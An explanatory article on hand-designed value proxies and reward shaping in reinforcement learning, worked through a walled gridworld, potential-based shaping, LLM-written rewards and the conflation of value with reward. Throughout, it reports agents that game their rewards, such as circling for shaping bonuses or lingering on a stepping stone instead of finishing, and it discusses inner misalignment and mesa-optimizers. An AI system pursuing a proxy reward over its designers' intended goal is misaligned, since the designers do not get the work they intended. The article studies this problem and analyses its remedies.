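# Hand-designed value proxies in neural network policies, and how they diverge from the intended goal

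## Rewards, values and stand-ins for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. If the agent started with an accurate estimate of the future reward to expect from every situation, it would have little left to learn, because it could keep moving to the best situation within reach. Usually nobody has such estimates at the start, including the designer. Designers therefore supply a simpler quantity, such as a robot's distance from its charging station or the balance of pieces on a chessboard. A quantity that stands in for expected future reward in this way is called a value proxy.

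In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed that a chess program should rate positions with a hand-written evaluation function, because no machine could follow every line of play to the end. Today the part of the agent that picks actions is usually a neural network, and a designer can supply the proxy as the reward, as a first estimate that learning later corrects, as a guide for search, or as weights fixed by hand. In each case the agent's choices depend, at least for a while, on a proxy that differs from the designer's intended goal.

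### A grid with a wall, and the terms it needs

In this example, an agent moves on a grid of seven columns and five rows, with row 1 at the top. It starts at column 2, row 3, written (2,3), and its designer wants it to reach the goal at (6,3) in as few moves as possible. A wall fills column 4 at rows 2, 3 and 4, leaving one opening above it and one below. The agent can move one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall or the edge leaves it in place.

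There are two ways to measure how far the agent has to go. The grid distance, also known as the Manhattan distance, adds the difference in columns to the difference in rows and ignores walls. From the start it is 4. The shortest real path runs up two rows, across four columns and down two, or the same thing by way of the bottom row, and takes 8 moves. Here are both numbers for every square, the grid distance first and the real one second:

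| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 | Col 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Row 2 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 6 | wall | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Row 3 | 5 / 9 | 4 / 8 (start) | 3 / 7 | wall | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 (goal) | 1 / 1 |
| Row 4 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 6 | wall | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Row 5 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

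The two agree on 23 of the 32 open squares. The other nine, including the start, are all to the left of the wall, in rows 2 to 4.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients in the standard form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. A *state*, s, is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next; on the grid that is just the agent's square. An *action*, a, is one of the choices open to the agent. The *transition* rule gives the next state, in general only as a set of probabilities. On the grid nothing is left to chance, so a plain function will do: the next state is f(s, a). The *reward*, r(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. Last comes the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an early one. The agent tries to make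 this sum as large as it can:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward on the eighth move counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as the same reward on the first. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) points out that a factor below 1 also keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end.

A *policy*, π, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Learning here means changing the policy until its total reward stops improving.

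*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two well-known reward choices that could be used on the grid. The first gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. With this reward, an agent has a reason to hurry only if γ is below 1, because otherwise a reward after eighty moves is worth as much as a reward after eight. The second gives the same non-zero amount on every step. A designer who wants speed would set that amount at −1, so that the agent does best by finishing early.

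Reward is immediate and value is long-term. The *optimal value* of a state, V\*(s), is the largest total that any policy can collect from there. The optimal value of an action, Q\*(s, a), is the largest total the agent can collect if it takes action a first and plays perfectly afterwards. For tasks without chance, Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the link between them in two lines:

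V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV\*(f(s, a))

The value of a square therefore depends on the values of its neighbours, and one can fill in the whole grid by working backwards from the goal, where the value is 0 because the task ends there. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting (γ = 1), V\* is minus the real distance to the goal. The start has value −8. Moving left from it leads to a square nine moves from the goal, so Q\* for that action is −1 − 9 = −10, while Q\* for up, down and right is −8. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and sets γ to 0.9, the start has value 0.9⁷, about 0.48. This changes the values of the squares but not their ranking.

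An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the best rating follows a *greedy plan*. If the ratings are V\*, the agent needs no other planning. On the grid, each greedy step cuts the real distance to the goal by one, and the agent arrives in eight steps. If the ratings instead come from the proxy, minus the grid distance, the agent moves from the start, rated −4, to its best neighbour, (3,3), rated −3, and gets stuck. All three open neighbours of (3,3) are rated −4, while pushing against the wall keeps the agent on a square rated −3, so it pushes against the wall forever. The square is a *local minimum*, a state other than the goal that the proxy rates as closer to the goal than all its neighbours.

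One remedy is *lookahead*. The agent tries out sequences of several moves in a model of the task, adds up the rewards along each, and rates only the state where each sequence ends. For a sequence of k moves with proxy V̂ the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV̂(end state)

Dong, Luo and Ma use a version of this in which a learned estimate of Q covers everything after the k-th move. The agent gets round the wall if it looks far enough ahead, but with four actions, each further move multiplies the number of possible sequences by four.

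Many networks consist of *ReLU units* (rectified linear units). To compute its output, max(0, w·x + b), a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. For example, a unit that takes the column number as input, with weight 1 and constant −4, outputs 0 in columns 1 to 4, then 1, 2 and 3 in columns 5, 6 and 7. A *ReLU network* combines many such units, so its output is always made of straight pieces. With a single input and one hidden layer of d units, there are at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues rely heavily on this limit.

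### Why designers reach for a proxy

For the grid, the reward closest to the intended goal is one given only at the goal square, but an untrained agent rarely gets there. Of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, 18 end at the goal, so an agent that picks eight moves at random succeeds about once in 3,600 attempts. On 32 squares this only delays learning, because a longer random walk will eventually reach the goal, but on larger tasks the agent may never reach it.

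*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that until the agent first succeeds, every attempt earns the same total reward, so none looks more promising than another. An agent that reaches (5,1) before running out of time scores 0, and so does one that spends the whole attempt in the far corner. A penalty of −1 per step doesn't help, since failed attempts of equal length still earn the same total. After the first success, the agent still has to work out which of its moves led to it.

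*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2020) recalls a very simple example of this from earlier work by Andrychowicz and colleagues. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular pattern. A child could reach it by comparing the two rows, but ordinary reinforcement learning methods fail. Purves and colleagues' variant replaces the bits with a row of digits that the agent has to move along and turn up one at a time.

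With nine digits of five values each, the task has about 17.6 million states by the paper's formula. Two of six training runs showed no sign of learning, even though they used hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended.

Giving the agent V\* would solve the problem, but V\* is what the agent is supposed to work out. Anyone who had it could skip the training and plan greedily with V\*. On the grid, a patient person can fill in the values by counting back from the goal, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and for a robot in a kitchen nobody would know where to begin. People turned to learning from reward partly because building such controllers by hand is notoriously hard (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

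The grid distance requires much less, only two subtractions and an addition. It gives the agent a signal on every square from the first move and is exactly right on most squares, but it leaves out the wall.

Sometimes the designer cannot express the intended goal exactly as a reward. A designer can do this for "reach (6,3) quickly", but any number attached to "keep the house in good order" will itself be a stand-in.

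### Three places where a gap can open

If the agent pushes against the wall at (3,3), that behaviour alone does not reveal the cause. The agent may be ranking squares by grid distance because the designer told it to. Or the designer's signal may have been sound, but the network had too few units to hold values that account for the detour, and learned something close to the straight-line slope. Or the signal and the network may both have been adequate, but all the training took place on grids without walls. On those grids, grid distance equals the length of the shortest path, so a network that ranks squares by grid distance gets a perfect score and training would not have corrected it.

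A policy can diverge from the intended goal because the designer supplies the wrong signal, such as a flawed reward, because the network cannot represent the right values, or because training does not instil them. Correcting the reward addresses the first problem and enlarging the network can address the second, but neither remedy can substitute for the other.

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, has names for two of these. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the match between the training objective and the programmers' intention *outer alignment*, and the match between the training objective and a trained network's internal objective *inner alignment*. The paper uses *inner alignment* only for a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that itself searches among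 possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. A network that does no such search can still have the wrong aim in the looser sense that its behaviour tracks the wrong thing. Limits on what a network can represent fall under neither term, but they deserve separate treatment because they can produce the same behaviour.

The word "aim" can mislead, because a system can achieve a result without optimising for it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because a person designed it to, but does not itself optimise for anything. Similarly, a network that reliably reaches the goal may contain a search, or only a set of reflexes tuned by training, and observing its success is not enough to tell which.

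Toy agents are worth studying largely because, on a small grid, a researcher knows the intended goal exactly and can compute V\* for every square. The researcher can then test the three explanations one at a time: compare the supplied signal with the true values, work out whether a network of a given size could represent those values, and retrain the same network with the wall moved. Dong and colleagues got their main result this way, using a task on a single line whose optimal values they could write as a formula. They proved that a network may need exponentially more units to approximate those values than to approximate the rules of the task. Without the formula, a poor score would have seemed to be the result of bad luck in training.

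With a large system, nobody has the table of true values, and the three causes are much harder to distinguish. Toy cases can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it occurs in larger systems, and some of the best-known are only thought experiments. For example, Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with a hypothetical maze agent whose training doors all happened to be red, and which might afterwards head for red objects instead of doors. The same paper says that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

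## Paying the agent for getting closer

The simplest way to use a distance is to put it into the reward and train the agent on that. A designer can penalize the agent for its distance after every move, give it a bonus whenever it gets closer, or reward it for the change in distance, so that moving away loses the reward gained by approaching. Each of these rewards makes a different behaviour optimal.

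### Charging for distance at every step

Suppose that after each move the agent receives minus the grid distance of the square it lands on, until it reaches the goal and the attempt ends. At (3,3), with the wall in front of it, the distance is 3. If the agent pushes against the wall forever, it pays 3 now, 3γ on the next move, 3γ² on the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). The seven-step detour lands on squares at distances 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it costs

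4 + 5γ + 4γ² + 3γ³ + 2γ⁴ + γ⁵

Setting the two costs equal and multiplying both by 1 − γ leaves

1 + γ = γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶

which holds at γ ≈ 0.755. Below that value, pushing against the wall is the optimal policy. At γ = 0.7, for instance, it costs 10 and the detour costs about 11.1. An agent that stays at the wall has then made no mistake and needs no more training, because it has found the best policy for the reward it receives. The fault lies in the reward.

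At γ = 0.9 the agent correctly prefers the detour, which has a total discounted penalty of 15.8, against 30 for waiting. Most experiments use discount factors at least that high, but the discount factor needed to make the detour worthwhile rises with the size of the obstacle. If the wall forced the agent to retreat ten steps instead of two before it could turn towards the goal, waiting would be optimal for every γ below about 0.977.

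Even above the threshold, the agent has to discover that the detour is better than waiting. At γ = 0.9, waiting for seven moves incurs a total penalty of 15.65, slightly less than the whole detour, so the detour has the smaller total only from the eighth move on. Any excursion that turns back before getting past the wall incurs a larger penalty than staying put. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves from (3,3), six reach the goal, about one in 2,700. Until it reaches the goal, the agent collects a lot of evidence that leaving the wall increases its penalty, which is accurate for the incomplete excursions it has tried.

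### A bonus for each step closer

A designer who dislikes all these negative numbers might pay +1 for each move that reduces the distance and nothing for any other move. Now the agent can earn money by going back and forth. Take an agent on a square next to the goal, with γ = 0.9. If it steps away and back forever, it collects

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²) ≈ 4.74

If the agent enters the goal, it collects 1 plus any bonus the designer gives for arriving. Unless that bonus exceeds about 3.74, the agent collects more reward by never finishing. At γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed 48.7, and with no discounting and no time limit, no finite bonus is enough.

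The best-known case is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a bicycle upright while driving it to a particular place. Shaping, a term from behavioural psychology, means adding rewards that guide a learner towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it headed for the goal, while heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and could complete the rest without being punished.

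The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short line of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives a total of 1. Without discounting, enough round trips will give more reward than reaching the goal, however large the goal reward is. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, a round trip gives −2, the same as under the original rewards.

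### Paying for the change in distance

That repair is a case of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put on a general footing. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any value proxy at all. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

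The theorem is that this extra reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. The shortest proof adds up the extra reward along one attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

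total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the first term disappears. It also disappears if the attempt never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ approaches 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change. If chance plays a part, this is true for every possible sequence and therefore for the average.

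Klassen's slides give the argument in terms of action values. For any policy, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action available in state s, so the actions' ranking and the differences between their values don't change. Shaping therefore preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

Let Φ be minus the grid distance to the goal, so that Φ(3,3) = −3 and the goal has potential 0. By the formula, every policy that starts at (3,3) should gain exactly 3. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps pushing against the wall receives 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 at each step, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. An agent that takes the detour receives −0.6, −0.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the discounted sum is also 3.

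Here are the totals from (3,3) under the three schemes, leaving out any reward for the goal itself:

| Behaviour from (3,3), γ = 0.9 | Minus the distance at every step | +1 for each approach | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the wall forever | −30 | 0 | 3 |
| Step left and back again forever | −35.3 | 4.74 | 3 |
| Take the detour to the goal | −15.8 | 3.32 | 3 |

The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to leave out, but without it a short-sighted agent stays at the wall, just as it does under the distance charge. The agent then gets +1 for an approach, −1 for a retreat and 0 for standing still. Pushing against the wall earns 0, and the detour earns −1 − γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶, which is zero at γ ≈ 0.755. The distance charge has the same break-even point because, along any path to the goal, the discounted sum of the uncorrected differences equals a constant plus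 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the distance charge. The two schemes therefore rank policies identically.

The converse, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in some task. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to the agent's moves or about the underlying rewards. Other shaping rewards can still work on particular tasks. For example, a calculation for this grid at γ = 0.9 shows that an approach bonus works there with a prize of 5 at the goal.

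### Where the attempt stops

The proof requires the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) to vanish, and on many tasks it does not do so by itself. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent prefers the state with no reward.

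Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state an attempt stops, even when it stops only because time has run out. This matters because most training runs cut attempts off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent on the grid gets eight moves from the start, where Φ is −4, with γ = 1. If it ends at (3,3), by the wall, the uncorrected shaping gives it 4 − 3 = 1. If it ends at (3,1), beside the opening, it gets 4 − 5 = −1. Both attempts failed and the original reward is the same for both, but the shaping gives the agent more for ending by the wall. With the potential set to 0 at the cut-off, both attempts get 4.

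This treatment is necessary only in attempts that end at (3,3). If the agent just passes through, the square keeps its usual potential.

The correction can cause a new problem. When time runs out at (3,3), the last push against the wall earns 0 − (−3) = 3, a large reward for being in a bad place. Over the whole attempt, this reward balances the earlier shaping rewards, but a learner that observes its square and not the time remaining may learn to value the square itself. Müller and Kudenko describe this problem in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and all the potentials had been lowered by a large constant. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out and did not recover before training ended.

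### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the policy an agent would have after learning perfectly, not how long learning takes or whether a particular learner gets there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between safety and benefit, and finds only partial analyses of benefit in the work it reviews. One of these, by Laud and DeJong, measures how many decisions separate an action from an informative reward. If shaping makes that number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

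The grid shows how little the guarantee can help on its own. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9 and minus the grid distance as the potential. From (3,3), the detour has a total return of 3.53 and pushing forever has a return of 3. The difference of 0.53 is the detour's return without shaping. But the first push gets a reward of +0.3, while the first step towards the opening gets −0.6. If the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every action, one push gives pushing the highest estimate, and from then on only random exploration will move the agent.

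Müller and Kudenko worked out when this happens. After an action's first trial, the agent's estimate of its value rises if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, and falls if it is smaller. Useful shaping should put the reward for moving toward the goal above that threshold, and the rewards for moving away and standing still below it. The potential in the last paragraph fails this test because standing still earns a positive reward on every square except the goal.

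One possible fix is to add a constant to the potential. If Φ is 7 minus the distance, pushing against the wall at (3,3) gives a reward of −0.4 instead of 0.3. But the goal must keep a potential of 0 while its neighbours now have 6, so the agent's first arrival gives 1 − 6 = −5. With a goal reward of 1 and estimates that start at 0, the potentials have to stay below 1. Dividing the potentials by 7 achieves this, so that arrival gives 0.14 and a push gives −0.06. However, a step up the column towards the opening gives −0.19, so pushing against the wall still looks like the least bad option nearby until the goal's reward has spread back through the agent's estimates.

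In Müller and Kudenko's grid, the distance was, in their words, a perfect oracle. They rewarded the agent only at the goal and tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. But for each estimate, only the potential with the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, even though the constant doesn't change how the potential ranks states.

Neural networks make the initial estimates harder to control, since each update can alter the network's output for states the agent has never visited. Müller and Kudenko also tested DQN, a standard method in which a deep network estimates the value of each action, on two small control problems with ten training runs for each setting. On Cart Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole. Constants of zero or below sped up learning compared with no shaping, while constants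 above zero kept performance close to nothing. On Mountain Car, the agent has to rock an underpowered car out of a valley, and the potential was the car's speed. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down each time it changes direction. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constants they tried. The sensitivity therefore also appears outside grids, although both problems are very small by the standards of deep learning.

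Discounting can also give small steps a reward with the wrong sign. When all potentials are negative, the discount pulls the next state's potential towards zero, so an agent far from the goal can earn a positive reward for moving slightly further away. On the grid with γ = 0.8, a step from distance 5 to distance 6 earns −4.8 + 5 = 0.2. When all potentials are positive, a small step towards the goal can earn a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids the problem for every step size, but they reduce it in their experiments with a potential that grows exponentially.

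Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the potential added to its initial action values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess at those values. A good guess speeds up learning, and the learner corrects a bad one with enough experience. According to the Brown University slides, a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged.

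That reassurance depends on the reward having the required form. The potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee, but many recent systems reward novelty, or compute a bonus from a network that is still learning, without making the bonus a difference of potentials. *Reward-Zero* (2026) warns that such signals can violate the theorem's assumptions and bias the policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, robotics has mainly relied on ordinary shaping, and most studies of whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning have used grid worlds and low-dimensional systems.

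### Walls that a learner cannot get round

If γ is 1 and nobody sets the final potential to 0, the leftover term makes each attempt's extra reward equal to minus the distance at which it ended, plus a constant. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied almost exactly this reward. An attempt that reaches the goal scores 1, and any other attempt scores minus its final distance. No failed attempt can score above 0, so reaching the goal is still the best thing to do, and the only difficulty is in learning to do it.

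The first example is a warped circular track on which the agent has five steps to reach a goal. From its starting position, moving in the direction that reduces the straight-line distance to the goal leads to a local minimum. During training, the agent's final positions were increasingly concentrated around that minimum.

Since they knew where the local minimum was, Trott and colleagues could add a reward for staying away from it. They called such a state an anti-goal. A failed attempt that ends in state s then scores

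min[0, −(distance from s to the goal) + (distance from s to the anti-goal)]

and with this change the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

On the grid with the wall, suppose the anti-goal is (3,3) and distances are grid distances. Ending at (3,3) scores −3, and so does ending at (3,2) or (3,1), because each step away from the goal is also a step away from the anti-goal. The score rises to −1 at (4,1), in the opening, and to 0 at (5,1). The first steps around the wall used to lower the score, but now they leave it unchanged, and the next steps raise it.

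Usually nobody knows where the local minima are. Trott and colleagues therefore let the agent make two attempts from the same start towards the same goal, and used the point where each attempt ended as the anti-goal for the other. The attempt that ends closer to the goal probably shows where training on distance alone would take the policy. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. As the agent gets better at the task, the reward goes back to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

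In a two-dimensional maze, with five runs for each method, an agent trained on the plain distance reward always learned to go into a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. Hindsight experience replay reached the goal in one run, as did a method that rewards the agent for reaching states it cannot predict well. Sibling Rivalry reached it in all five. The distance reward also failed in a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot, where the wall has the same effect as the one on the grid.

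In a third task, which has no wall, the agent moves over a 13 × 13 board of pixels and switches them on or off to match a target picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, and the agent never has to increase it. But early in training its moves are close to random, and a random switch is more likely to spoil a correct pixel than to fix a wrong one. The agent soon learns to stop switching pixels and makes no further progress. The same thing happened in a construction task in the block-building video game Minecraft, where the agent rewarded for getting closer stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts. So even without a wall, when reducing the distance leads toward the goal from every state, a distance reward can mislead an agent whose current policy is bad enough.

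Sibling Rivalry moves some of the work from designing the reward to tuning the algorithm. When Trott and colleagues stretched the U-shaped maze until nearly every point in it scored worse than the dead end, success depended strongly on the choice of ε. The method also needs complete attempts, and the designer must be able to start two of them under the same conditions.

In these mazes, properly corrected potential-based shaping would have had no effect on a learner that only compares the total rewards of whole attempts from the same start. With the final potential set to 0, the shaping adds the same amount to every attempt's total. The distance reward gave a strong signal because it left out the correction, and that signal led the agent into the dead end.

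Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided distance rewards by changing where the attempts begin. In one task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints has to place a ring over a tight-fitting peg 15 centimetres tall and slide it to within 3 centimetres of the bottom. They explain that a reward based on the ring's distance from the bottom of the peg produces a policy that puts the ring down beside the peg, because the agent never learns to lift it over the top first. In another task, the arm has to insert a key into a keyhole, turn it a quarter turn clockwise, push it forward and turn it back.

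Their method rewards only success, but starts the arm right next to the finished position. A short burst of random movement from there produces new starting positions. Training concentrates on those from which the arm succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and the next burst begins from these. The starting positions spread outwards from the goal as the agent improves. The method requires a designer who can reset the arm to any position and supply one example of the finished state, and a task that is more or less reversible. Without the spreading, the trained arm succeeded from about 10% of starting positions on the ring task and 2% on the key task, essentially those where the task was almost finished at the start.

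In an appendix, Florensa and colleagues added a distance penalty to this method, which seemed natural because the finished position was already known. The penalty made little difference on the ring task but did considerable harm on the key task. They argue that the arm can learn from nearby positions without the penalty, while from far away the distance is not a useful guide and leads the policy to a poor local optimum. The ring result is consistent with the earlier example of the ring left beside the peg, because here the arm had already practised with the ring on the peg before it faced the harder starts. The penalty may have done more harm on the key task because the key has to turn away from its final orientation and back again, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

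### Rewards written by language models

Designing a shaping reward by hand takes expertise and many attempts, and since about 2023 researchers have used language models to do it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) describes two well-known systems. Eureka has a model write reward functions as code and runs an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates in fast simulators. Text2Reward writes reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment.

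Wang and colleagues studied why such rewards fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write reward functions from descriptions of tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. They then trained agents on these rewards with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policy networks. One task, DoorKey-8×8, requires the agent to find a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. Agents trained with only the original reward succeeded 2.3% of the time at the end of training, compared with an average of 58.3% for those trained with a reward the model had written in a single attempt.

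The ten runs behind that average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation came from which reward function the model wrote, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. With some functions the agent solved the task almost every time, and with others it hardly ever did.

One of the bad reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect it, and succeeded in about 5% of attempts. The bicycle agent had failed in the same way 28 years earlier, but here a language model designed the reward, which did not even depend on the direction of the goal. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, stepping forward on every move forever would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. The other common fault was that the language model misread the interface, for example by mixing up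 the numbers that stand for the different actions. A complete description of the interface removed those errors.

The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the rewards in these experiments. As Wang and colleagues point out, nothing makes the model include the discount correction, and the reward functions may contain other terms, such as penalties for standing still. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once, like one for picking up the key, can change which route is best.

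This method tests the reward function instead of restricting its form. After an agent trains on the new function for 500 attempts, the program checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. The model can revise its code up to three times. On DoorKey-8×8, this raised the success rate to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a human-written reward. On KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door, it raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the human-written reward.

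The cause of the improvement is less clear. When Wang and colleagues kept the general list of common mistakes in the prompt but removed the specific warnings, success on DoorKey-8×8 was still 87.6%, and the difference was not statistically reliable. They also compared revised rewards with one-shot rewards written from equally good instructions, using three language models on two tasks. After correction for multiple testing, none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revision. Much of the gain may come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

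The warning can also be wrong, because an agent halfway through learning a hard task looks much like one that has settled for the bonuses. In a small follow-up with three runs per setting, removing the check for reward collected without success raised the KeyCorridor result from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had been rejecting rewards that were working slowly.

On some tasks, any kind of shaping lowered the success rate. In LavaGap, where the agent must find its way past lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping, 54.4% with revised rewards, and 38.2% with one-shot rewards. In FourRooms, a grid divided by walls with gaps in them, agents reached the goal in 27.2% of attempts without shaping, 23.3% with revised rewards, and 17.7% with rewards that people had designed and tuned by hand.

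## Rewarding a stepping stone as if it were the goal

The bicycle agent and the MiniGrid agent that walked in circles both kept collecting reward for behaviour that is useful only as a step towards something else. A designer who rewards such behaviour has treated value as reward. The square next to the goal has a high value because the goal is one move away, but reaching that square achieves nothing in itself. If the agent receives that value as reward on every visit, it may get the most reward by staying there.

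This mistake does harm even when the values are accurate. On the grid with the wall, let the true reward be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The square at (5,3), between the wall and the goal, then has value 1. Suppose the designer mixes a share β of value into the reward, so that the reward for each move is 1 − β times the true reward plus β times the value of the square where the agent lands. Entering the goal gives 1 − β, because the attempt ends there and the goal square has value 0. Pushing against the wall from (5,3) leaves the agent in place and gives β every time, for a discounted total of β/(1 − γ) = 10β if it never stops. The agent therefore gets more reward by never finishing once β exceeds 1/11, about 9%. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%.

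The grid distance was a poor guide for the agent because it did not account for the wall. V\* fully accounts for the wall, but the agent still stops one square short.

### A small share of value, the worst possible policy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this error conflation and give it an exact definition. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V\* to degree β if

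c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. The paper rates a policy by its average reward per step over a run that never ends. In that setting, the value of a state is the total reward, over and above the long-run average, that the best policy can expect from there.

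Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | To the stepping stone with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Stepping stone | −1 | To the goal | No change |
| Goal | M | Back to the common state | Back to the common state |

Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Now suppose the designer knows that the agent must cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and so changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to +1.

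| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the stepping stone and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The proxy rates lingering on the stepping stone almost five times as high as the intended cycle. Under the true reward, lingering is worse than doing nothing, and no policy is worse than lingering, because no state has a reward below −1.

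A small amount of conflation is enough to produce this result. If the common state has value 0, the stepping stone has value 18.63, because the agent receives rewards of −1 and then 20, minus the average reward of 0.19 for each of the two steps. The goal has value 19.81. A proxy reward of 1 on the stepping stone therefore corresponds to a β of about 0.10. Lingering becomes the best policy at a β of about 0.06, where the proxy reward on the stepping stone is only 0.2.

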